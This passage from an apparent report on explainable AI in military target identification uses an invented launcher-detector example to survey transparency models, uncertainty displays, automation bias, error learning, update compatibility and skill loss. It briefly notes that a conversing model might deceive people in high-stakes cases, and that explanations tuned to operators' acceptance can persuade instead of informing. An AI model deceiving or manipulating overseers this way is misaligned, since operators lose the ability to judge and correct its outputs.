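| Reads 25 explanations out of 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Reads every explanation and views each image for 35 seconds | 90 | 40 |

If she reads every explanation, she falls behind by almost six vehicles an hour, and about 46 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. She will more likely cut something to keep up. The last row is the most worrying because she meets the quota and is on record as opening every explanation, but she makes time for them by looking less at the vehicle. The people with clear models may have missed the third bathroom in the same way.

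Reading 25 of the 40 explanations is better if she picks the right 25. She will probably pick the cases where she disagrees with the label or isn't sure, so nobody will examine the explanation when she and the detector make the same mistake. The schedule also leaves no slack, so one blurred image that takes two minutes to view will delay the vehicles waiting behind.

A shorter explanation fits more easily. Suppose that weighing the label takes 10 of her 50 seconds of viewing, and that the ratios for highlights, charts and text apply to her. Highlights would add 9 seconds, a bar chart 22 and a written description 30, so only the written description would overrun. A confidence score is even quicker. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that individual explanations improved non-experts' performance no more than confidence scores did. But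 a score may not make her check. In the experiment on carbohydrates, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference.

Whether she has time for the 30-second wait depends on when it starts. If the console hides the label for the first 30 of the 50 seconds she spends on the image, she forms her own view without losing any time. If the wait starts after she has finished looking, it exceeds her 25 spare seconds before she has read anything.

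The commander can also give operators more time per vehicle by accepting a lower rate or adding people, although in wartime the pressure is usually to go faster. At 105 seconds per vehicle instead of 90, he needs seven operators to do the work of six.

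## What does the interface show, and what does it hide?

An operator spends her time with each vehicle looking at a screen. She can't see the launcher detector's calculation, and if she controls the drone from a distance, she can't see the road either, so she understands both only through what the console displays.

Suppose the console draws a box around a vehicle only if the detector's score is at least 0.50. An empty stretch of road on the operator's screen may mean that the detector found no launcher there, or that it gave one a score of 0.48. If nobody has told her about the cut-off, she can't tell these two cases apart. An engineer who reads the raw scores can see that many are close to the cut-off, but the operator sees only whether there is a box, so every result looks certain to her.

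### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. At the first level, the operator notices a truck and a school on the same road. At the second, she realises that the truck may be a threat and that a strike near the school could kill children. At the third, she expects the truck to reach the school in two minutes. Each level depends on the one before, because she can't predict the path of a truck she hasn't noticed.

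*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes two common ways to measure this. In one, people rate their own awareness after a task. In the other, researchers pause the task, blank the screen and ask factual questions, such as where the truck was and where it was heading. Someone who missed the school doesn't know she missed it, so her self-rating won't reflect the gap, a weakness shared by all questionnaires about understanding. Factual questions can reveal the gap, but only if the researchers ask about the school.

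### A model for transparent displays

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's levels to displays for agents, meaning machines that act with some independence. It proposes that the display show what the agent is doing and intends to do (level 1), why (level 2), and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain that is (level 3).

The launcher detector only labels vehicles, so suppose the drone also has software that plans its flight and proposes a second pass over the truck. The table lists Endsley's levels next to the display's, using invented details.

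| Level | What the operator needs to know about the situation | What the display shows about the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A truck is on the road near a school | Label "rocket launcher", score 0.87; proposal to make a second pass from the east |
| 2 | The truck may be a threat, and a strike could harm children | The detector responded to a long tube; trees block the view from the west |
| 3 | The truck will reach the school in two minutes | The second pass will take three minutes and has a 70% chance of giving a clear view |

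The operator needs both columns to see that the second pass will come too late. The display can't show her the whole left-hand column because nobody trained the detector to recognise schools. Even a perfect explanation of the detector would leave out the school, so she still needs to look at the image.

The display's levels, unlike Endsley's, don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected result. But if the display leaves out the reason and she doesn't know that the label depended on a tube, she won't think to check whether the tube is really the arm of a crane.

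Chen and colleagues also didn't expect transparency to always increase trust. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, people should trust it less.

### How the model performed in tests

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants acted as the operator of several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a main plan and a backup. Each participant worked with a basic display, one that added the agent's reasoning, and one that also added its uncertainty. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the results. Adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent's advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty as well increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Showing the agent's uncertainty therefore helped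 people mainly when its advice was wrong.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports convoy experiments in which more information did not always help. In the first, 60 participants aged 18 to 32, recruited through the University of Central Florida, each guided three simulated vehicles through a town while watching camera feeds for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from a commander's messages, such as news that a hazard on the original route had cleared.

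RoboLeader gave one group only its recommendation and another group a reason as well. A third group also learned how old the information behind the reason was, for example one, four or six hours.

| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, on average (out of 6) | People who accepted at least one (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 18 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 11 |
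| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14 |

When RoboLeader gave no reason, people accepted about half of its wrong suggestions. A reason probably helped because they could compare it with what the commander had told them. Also showing the age of the information removed much of this benefit. Wright and colleagues think it made the message ambiguous. Someone who reads that a report of fog is four hours old has to guess whether the fog is still there, and may find it easier to leave the decision to RoboLeader.

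The age of information can matter a great deal in combat, so designers still have reason to show it. An operator may need help interpreting it, such as a note that fog in the area usually clears within three hours.

In the second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people wrongly deferred to it, and differences between individuals mattered more. The age of the information still seemed to make people defer too readily. How much an explanation helps therefore depends partly on what else is on the screen. An operator with a clear image of the truck bed may gain little from a note about the tube.

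### What the reviews disagree about

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), written by the researchers who developed the model, reports that performance consistently improved across their studies as agents became more transparent. But a report by Australia's DST Group, a defence research agency, found conflicting results on what to display. In one study, trust rose only when people saw the agent's uncertainty, while in another, showing its reasoning increased trust and also showing its uncertainty made no further difference. Showing uncertainty also made one system seem easier to use and another seem harder.

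Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, who study automation in nuclear power plants, were more critical. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020) points out that experimenters put different information on displays that were supposed to represent the same level, so when a prediction failed, either the model or the display might be at fault. The model is named after situation awareness, but results on situation awareness were sparse and weak, and Mercado's experiment had no reported results on it. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted more experiments to include a comparison group without the model's displays.

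*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments on transparency. The trend was generally positive, but results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the new information fitted into the main display. The evidence was most promising for people who supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. For them, transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without increasing mental workload.

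Other reviewers think the extra information may have drawbacks. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that displays based on the Army model improved performance and trust in simulations, but also increased workload and slowed decisions under certain conditions.

This work supports giving reasons to people who have to accept or reject a machine's proposals, but it doesn't show that a display with all three levels is always best. The experiments of the 2010s used simulated agents with fairly limited behaviour, which are poor stand-ins for the systems of 2026.

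Another disagreement is about timing. The National Academies expect operators in fast-moving situations to rely on what the display shows at that moment, and to use explanations mainly to improve their mental model afterwards. Their report also cites Miller (2021), who argued that people in demanding military settings may be too busy even for a transparent display, so they have to learn about the system before or after a mission.

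A newer experiment gives some support for learning afterwards. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised uncrewed ground vehicles, and their performance improved significantly after a training review. But this result comes from comparing the same people before and after the review, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

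### What does a score of 87% mean?

Some designers have proposed showing operators the probability that an object is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough for an operator to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the console should show 87% certainty or 13% uncertainty.

A detector can't determine whether a vehicle is lawful to attack. It can estimate whether the vehicle is a launcher, but a launcher in a museum, or one beside a crowded school, may not be lawful to attack. The label on the screen should therefore name the kind of object detected, and people should decide whether to call it a "target".

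The score may mislead even as an estimate about the vehicle. Suppose testers showed the detector equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, and 87 of every 100 vehicles that scored 0.87 were launchers. In that test, a score of 0.87 raised the odds that a vehicle was a launcher from 1:1 to 87:13, a factor of about 6.7.

On the road the drone is watching, only one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, so the odds before the score are 1:19. If launchers and other vehicles look the same as they did in testing, a score of 0.87 raises the odds to about 6.7:19, which is a probability of 26%. The detector and the number on the screen are the same as before, but roughly three out of four vehicles with that score are now something else. (All these figures are invented.)

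The operator can't work this out from the score. Either someone has to tell her how common launchers are in the area, or the console has to adjust the score to account for it, and that adjustment may rest on poor intelligence.

A single number also mixes or omits several kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies list four, which apply to the launcher as follows:

- Data: dust may cover the lens, or the image may be ten minutes old.
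- Comprehension: the long shape may be a tube or the arm of a crane.
- Projection: the truck may turn off before it reaches the school.
- Decision: a second pass may not produce a clearer image.

The score of 0.87 mainly concerns comprehension. The operator knows what to do about the doubt if the console adds "image ten minutes old" or "partly hidden by trees", but not if it shows only "13% uncertain". As the convoy experiment showed, though, she also has to know how to interpret the added note.

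### Certainty or uncertainty?

The two ways of writing the score are mathematically equivalent, but people may react to them differently. In their research on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to avoid risks when they think about possible gains and to take them when they think about possible losses. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that military displays show a mission's chance of success rather than its chance of failure.

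That advice is about choosing between plans, and it may not suit identifying a target. A console that shows only "87% launcher" draws attention to the launcher and leaves out the possibility that most needs checking. Adding "13% something else" draws attention to the people who may be in a crane truck. It is safer to show both, for example "Of 100 vehicles like this, 87 were launchers and 13 were not", as long as the figures come from tests in similar conditions.

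Psychologists disagree about how much such wording helps. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which people reasoned better with counts like these than with probabilities, and another in which people still made the usual errors. The scale also affects how large a change looks. An increase in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but as odds it goes from 19:1 to 99:1, which looks about five times better. As an error rate, it falls from five in 100 to one in 100.

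Visual cues can make uncertainty easier to compare. In a study of automated air traffic control that Chen and colleagues describe, colours and symbols showing the range of uncertainty worked better than a single probability. In another experiment, people's performance dropped less under heavy demands when information was marked green, yellow or red for reliability.

A picture can also contain too much information. One research team combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. The icon takes up little space on the screen, but Chen and colleagues warned that users would have to remember many combinations of colour and position, and that two icons could look almost identical but mean different things.

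### Does a simple display reduce complexity?

US policy requires that the interfaces of autonomous weapons be "readily understandable to trained operators". Puscas warns that people may misread such wording as a demand for simplicity. She writes that some people think good interface design can reduce technical and tactical complexity to a manageable level, but experts in cognitive systems engineering reply that it only hides the complexity from users.

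In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about where it pointed and didn't want to control the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, so designers built interfaces that handled those movements automatically. The aircraft was as complex as before, but the operators had less to do and could focus more on the mission.

A compact display can also add information. Chen and colleagues describe a map that gives the largest icons to the vehicles that can reach a target soonest and fades those with unsuitable equipment. When the software recommends a vehicle further away, an operator can see why at a glance, because the nearest vehicle's icon is large but faint. Without the fading, the map would be simpler, but the recommendation would look like a mistake.

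The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers hide too much. Skraaning and colleagues explain that the aircraft's larger engines made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated too steep a climb. MCAS gave pilots no sign that it was active, and Boeing left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving from older 737s. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed everyone on board after a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down wrongly and the pilots struggled to counter a system they couldn't see.

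Boeing had assumed that MCAS would work reliably in the background. The system made the new aircraft feel like the old one, which was simpler for pilots as long as the sensor worked. When the sensor failed, pilots had to deal with all the hidden complexity at once, close to the ground.

Yet some systems work very well even though their workings are hidden from the user. Drivers don't have to understand electronic stability control for it to correct a skid, and Skraaning and colleagues note that it saves thousands of lives a year. They also warn that showing operators everything about an automated system can overload them and distract them from their main tasks.

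A display can leave out a part of the system if the operator never has to deal with that part's failure. Otherwise, she needs to know that the part exists, when it is active and how to take over from it. The launcher detector's millions of parameters can stay hidden because she couldn't correct them. But the console should show when snow has taken the detector outside its tested conditions, because she then has to stop relying on its labels.

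The test can be hard to apply, because designers have to foresee which parts can fail. They may also have other reasons for hiding something. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing's meeting minutes contained a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training.

### Systems that answer questions

A fixed display shows answers to the questions its designers expected. A console with a language model could let the operator ask her own, such as "Why not a crane truck?" or "What would change the label?" She could then choose the contrast she cares about, which would solve part of the problem that van Fraassen identified.

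It would also give her a second system to understand, because the detector produces the label but the language model writes the answer. That answer has the same weakness as any written rationale, especially if the language model has access only to the image and the label, not to the detector's calculation.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to factual questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the answers with longer explanations were no more accurate.

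In a hypothetical example, a language model labels 100 vehicles and gets 70 right. After reading its short answers, the operator is 75% confident in them on average, which is five percentage points too high. Longer answers with the same conclusions raise her average confidence to 85%, which is 15 points too high. If she examines an image closely only when her confidence is below 80%, the longer answers will lead her to skip checking many labels, including wrong ones.

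Steyvers and colleagues tested rewording the explanations as a remedy. When an explanation expressed doubt in line with the model's internal estimate of its confidence, people's judgements became more accurate. This works only as well as the estimate does, so a model whose estimate is too high would still produce confident text.

All three models predate 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller today. The newer experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol didn't vary explanation length, so it can't show whether the effect has changed.

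The preference for longer explanations is older than language models. The National Academies describe early AI explanations as tending towards "soliloquies", which set out a system's whole chain of reasoning whether or not the listener wanted it. Today's systems can stop after one sentence and wait for a question, but only if someone designs them to.

### Fitting an explanation to the observer

An interface can serve different observers by arranging information in layers. The top layer of the operator's display might show the label, the main reason for it and the most important doubt about it. She could open a second layer to see similar past cases and the next most likely label. The tester could open a still deeper layer to see error rates by terrain and weather.

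Layers save time, but the operator is unlikely to open them when she and the detector make the same mistake. A warning that the detector is outside its tested conditions should therefore appear without her asking. The National Academies still list as an open research question whether information should appear continuously, in sequence or on demand.

An adaptive interface makes some of these choices for her. Puscas describes an approach in which the system builds a model of its user, adjusts its guidance to her feedback and alerts her when it needs input or can't determine the answer. It could also stop if it detected that someone else had suddenly taken over the controls. Researchers have used eye movements to estimate people's workload in air traffic control simulations. In theory, a console could use such data to simplify the display when an operator is overloaded.

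However, an overloaded operator may be facing an unusual situation, when she most needs the details that the console removes. Adaptation can also confuse her. Puscas's source for this approach lists three things that change while people work with a learning system: the user's mental model, the actual situation and the AI model. With an adaptive console, the display changes too. If a warning disappears from the screen, the operator may not know whether the danger has passed, the detector's estimate has changed or the console has hidden the warning to reduce her workload.

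Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that a language model should actively help a person understand it through conversation. The model would work out what the person knows, correct misunderstandings and choose its next explanation accordingly, as a good teacher does. They contrast this with methods that inspect a model's internal workings without its help.

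Such a conversation could help a vehicle specialist and a data scientist reach the same understanding, though the specialist might need to learn what a score means and the data scientist what a launcher looks like with its tube lowered. It might also help experts learn ideas that a machine has discovered. The grandmasters learned such ideas from AlphaZero's moves, but in a conversation experts could also ask about the parts they don't follow.

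Kim and colleagues acknowledge limits to their research proposal. A conversation may leave out things that an inspection would find, so they consider the approach less suitable for high-stakes safety cases in which the model might deceive people. The approach is also hard to evaluate because the person's answers shape the explanation. Two operators may have quite different conversations with the same system, and a tester can't easily tell whether one understood more because of the system or because she asked better questions.

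### Persuasion and conflicting accounts

Much of what makes a system's explanation clear to someone also makes it convincing. The National Academies note that an explanation gains credibility when it uses the terms and formats of the listener's field. A machine that uses pilots' terms may earn the trust people give to pilots, regardless of what it says. A vehicle specialist may find "raised tube on a reinforced bed" more convincing than a list of image features, even if the detector responded to a shadow.

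The danger is greatest if the system learns from operators' reactions. If the manufacturer adjusts explanations according to how often operators accept the label, it will keep the ones that lead operators to agree, which may not be the ones that help them recognise errors. A better measure would be appropriate reliance, meaning whether operators accept correct labels and reject wrong ones, but testers often can't know which labels are wrong in the field.

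Different accounts can also mislead a team. In the launcher example, the operator reads about the tube on the console, an analyst sees a similar vehicle from an earlier mission, and the commander sees a summary of test results. When they discuss what they saw, they may think they have three pieces of evidence for a launcher, although all three accounts describe the same output from one detector.

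The earlier figures show how serious this could be. If one in 20 vehicles is a launcher, a score of 0.87 means a 26% chance that the truck is a launcher. If the team wrongly treats two accounts of that score as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 6.7 twice, the chance appears to be 70%. With three accounts, it appears to be 94%, even though the team has learned nothing new about the truck.

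Separate accounts can also cause the opposite problem. The operator may reject the label because she sees a crane arm where the console described a tube, while the commander, who never heard about the tube, doesn't understand her objection. An investigator would later have to reconstruct three different explanations. If each came from a conversation, the investigator could learn little from one screen about what the other people had read.

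Tailoring is still worthwhile, because an explanation that suited the developer would be useless to an operator with five seconds. It is safest to adapt only the amount of detail and the vocabulary. Everyone should see the same label, main reason, known doubts and image time, and the interface should make clear that these come from one detector. Each person should also be able to open a colleague's view, so that a commander who hears an objection about a crane arm can look at the tube himself.

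## What does experience with a system teach?

The operator learned from experience, not from her console, that the launcher detector mistakes crane trucks for launchers in low sun. She saw the detector make the mistake several times and found out afterwards what the vehicles were. What she knows about its limits depends on which cases she happened to see, in what order, and whether anyone told her how they turned out.

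### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which a simulated AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button to get the correct answer, which earned nothing. They saw the result after each object.

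The researchers chose at random which objects were defective, so players could not learn to judge the objects on their own. Players could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, one player began to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. Later she learned to override these too, and after one more mistake she realised that colour didn't matter. She made far more mistakes before the 45th object than after it, although the rule involved only two of the three features she could see.

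Players did better when one simple rule described Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others. But when it also failed on 15% of the other objects, they hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice.

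The payments may explain part of this. Accepting Marvin's answer on those other objects still earned a cent on average, but about one time in seven it lost the player 16 cents, so the right choice often looked like a mistake. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

A real detector's errors will probably seem irregular to the operator, because she can't see everything that affects its output. Two trucks that look the same to her may produce different outputs. She can learn that it often fails on crane trucks in low sun, but its occasional failures elsewhere will seem random.

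### Why rare failures stay unknown

Marvin failed often enough for players to find a pattern. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 uses is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The table gives the chance of seeing no failure at other failure rates.

| Failure rate | In 100 uses | In 1,000 uses | In 3,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
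| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

After 100 uses without a failure, an operator can be sure that the detector isn't wrong one time in five. But she has almost no way to tell a detector that fails once in 1,000 uses from one that fails once in 10,000. Even if she sees a failure, she can't tell from a single case whether the light, the angle or the type of truck caused it.

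She also has to find out that the label was wrong. In a hypothetical example, she reviews 320 vehicles in an eight-hour shift, and a certain failure occurs with one vehicle in 1,000. If she learned the true identity of every vehicle, she would need more than nine shifts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. If she learned it for only one vehicle in 50, she would need about 470 shifts.

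Failures may also cluster. The detector might work well all summer and then mislabel a fifth of the vehicles on the first snowy day. The correct labels she saw over the summer would make her too confident in its labels that day.

Testers can fill some of these gaps because they can collect thousands of cases with known answers. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers look for groups of cases on which a system performs differently and describe them to its users. A note that the detector mislabels 30% of crane trucks in low sun (an invented figure) could save the operator months of trial and error. Such descriptions can't help with conditions that nobody has tested.

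### First impressions

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested whether it matters which cases people see first. They asked 110 university students to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students searched 30 cooking videos with a tool based on a neural network that recognised actions and objects. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples.

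All the students checked the same rules, but some began with rules that showed the tool's strengths and others with rules that showed its weaknesses. Students who saw the strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at.

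About half of the students also saw explanations, including the parts of a video that the tool had used and its confidence in what it had recognised. The explanations didn't remove the effect of order. When the students later predicted how the tool would classify new pictures, they were right about 60% of the time whether or not they had seen explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

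*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani et al., 2026), a newer and larger study, found much smaller effects. In its first experiment, 359 people recruited online looked at blurred photographs in which a fictitious AI had drawn a box to mark a face. They had six seconds to accept the box or move it. The box was in the right place 60% of the time overall, but some people saw most of the errors early and others saw most of them late.

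The order in which people saw the AI's errors had little effect on how accurately they placed the boxes, and no detectable effect on their trust in the AI. On difficult images where the AI's box was wrong, people who had seen many errors early agreed with the AI slightly less. Their own box covered 19% of the AI's on average, compared with 24% for those who saw most errors late.

The difference between the tasks may explain the different results. People could usually see for themselves whether a box was around a face, so they had little need for a general opinion of the AI. The students had to watch videos to check the search tool, and they could avoid that work by relying on a first impression. If this is right, first impressions matter most when checking is difficult, as it is for an operator looking at a blurred truck.

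### Updates that break what people have learned

A new version of a system can be more accurate and still lead to worse decisions. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed how this happens with the Marvin game. After 75 of 150 objects, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new version only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. For other players, the new version also added errors on objects Marvin had previously got right.

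Players earned more when the update only removed errors. When it introduced new errors, they earned less than players who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to override the updated version.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In an invented example, the old launcher detector classifies 800 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. Its 200 errors are all crane trucks in low sun, which the operator has learned to check, and the operator catches every error. The new detector classifies 850 vehicles correctly. It still mislabels 110 of the crane trucks, along with 40 vehicles on snow that the old version got right.

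The compatibility score is 760 out of 800, or 95%. The detector now makes 50 fewer errors, but the operator still trusts it on snow, so she accepts 40 wrong labels, up from 0.

Actual retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then retrained them on 5,000. The new models were more accurate but scored only 40% to 76% on compatibility. Ordinary updates may cause less disruption, since few developers increase their training data 25-fold at once.

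Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version to minimise *L* + *λD*, where *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right, and *λ* is the weight given to *D*. In these tests, a moderate weight made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a high weight could reduce accuracy considerably.

Telling people about an update may also help. In the second experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, 354 people corrected boxes in two sessions and believed the AI had changed in between. In the first session, the AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. In the second, it was right 60% of the time for everyone, and all three groups agreed with it about equally often. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

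Starting afresh with a new version would stop an operator's distrust of the old one from carrying over to a better one. However, she may also discard knowledge that is still correct, such as the warning about crane trucks. She needs to know which old failures remain and which failures are new, and testers can find out by running both versions on the same images.

Frequent updates leave operators little time to learn from experience how a system fails. If the hypothetical operator works 20 shifts a month and learns the true identity of one vehicle in 50, she has 128 confirmed cases a month. There is an 88% chance that none of them is a failure if the detector fails on one vehicle in 1,000. If the manufacturer updates the detector every month, she probably won't see a confirmed failure of a given version before it is replaced.

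Training operators is even harder when a system keeps learning after delivery. Puscas notes that such a system learns differently in training and in operation, so developers can't easily give operators a model of its behaviour to practise with. She also warns of habit transfer, in which people keep using a new interface like the old one.

### The ironies of automation

Experience with an automated system can also weaken the skills that people need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and similar systems. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can, but they leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

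Automation makes both tasks harder. People find it very difficult to keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may be out of practice when she has to take control after years of monitoring. She also needs time to work out what is going on, and an automatic controller may have hidden a growing fault by compensating for it.

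Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant had often run it by hand, but later generations wouldn't have those skills. Similarly, an analyst who identified vehicles from photographs for ten years before the detector arrived can still recognise a crane truck, but her successor may never have looked at an image without the detector's boxes on it. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that least often need human help may require the most spending on training.

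Her paper presented an argument but no experiment. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested part of that argument in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. When machines did more of the work, people performed better in routine operation and their workload tended to fall, but they had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when the machine recommended or chose actions as well as analysing information.

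The lumberjack effect is the finding that failures are worse when a machine does more of the work. People sometimes describe it as a finding that more reliable automation leads to worse failures. That is a separate claim, though high reliability can cause a similar problem because it gives people few failures to learn from.

The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had not found it when professional operators worked in realistic simulations of nuclear power plants. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that those experiments weren't a proper test of what happens when automation fails.

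*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving operators more to do by dividing a large AI system into small parts, each with a purpose and procedure that people can easily understand. The operator would set priorities and decide when to use each part. In railway control, one part might list the trains that a blocked track will affect, but a part that selects the best new routes would combine too many decisions. This design could help people keep their skills and their understanding, but Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system.

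### Evidence of skill loss

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for skill loss among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on live video of the bowel during colonoscopy. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from the three months before the system was introduced and the rest from the three months after, when the doctors were using it for only some patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

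One explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. However, this was an observational study, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate without it. Lost skill can't easily explain that result, unless the AI was of little help. The number of examinations also rose considerably after the AI was introduced, and busier doctors may have missed more. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

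Some skills last longer without practice than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If this applies to the launcher detector, an operator may still be able to use the console long after she has lost the habit of identifying vehicles herself.

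### When slight familiarity misleads

General familiarity with AI is different from experience with one system. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the effects of general familiarity in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion that the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also asked how familiar people were with AI, how much they had used it and what they knew about it.

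People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its suggestions. People with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The participants were members of the public who had little opportunity to learn how the suggestions failed. The researchers couldn't assign people a background in AI, so education or occupation may account for some of the differences. The experiment didn't test any courses, but a short introductory course might make a cautious recruit overconfident.

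*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* argues that people need to understand a system's technology and also analyse how it behaves. In its online study, people who won more often with an AI partner estimated its abilities more accurately. They may have won more often because they understood their partner, or they may have been better players who also learned faster.

### What training can add

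Training can show an operator failures that she would rarely see at work. Bahner and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of such training on 24 people who managed a technical process in a simulation, with help from an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not. But the training didn't completely prevent them from checking too little, which was associated with following wrong diagnoses. The results support showing trainees real failures, although the experiment was small and used a much simpler system than those of 2026.

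If 20 of every 100 training images have wrong labels but the real rate is one in 1,000, a trainee may come to reject too many correct labels. Nourani and colleagues recommend a guided introduction in which designers choose which predictions people see and in what order. For the launcher detector, an instructor could mix successes and failures from the start, tell trainees how much more common failures are in training than in the field, and reveal the correct answer after each image. This seems sensible, but nobody has shown that it both reduces operators' errors and gives them an accurate picture of the system.

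Simulation lets people practise dangerous failures safely and repeat rare ones many times. In 2013, Casner and colleagues tested how well such practice carries over by giving eighteen airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as it did in their regular training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when it came unexpectedly.

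A simulator session should therefore include surprises, as well as many cases in which nothing goes wrong. Bainbridge added that instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so operators also have to learn general strategies for diagnosing faults. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Similarly, an operator could practice by labeling some vehicles before the console shows her the detector's answer. But researchers have little direct evidence on how much practice people need to keep their skills when they work with modern AI.

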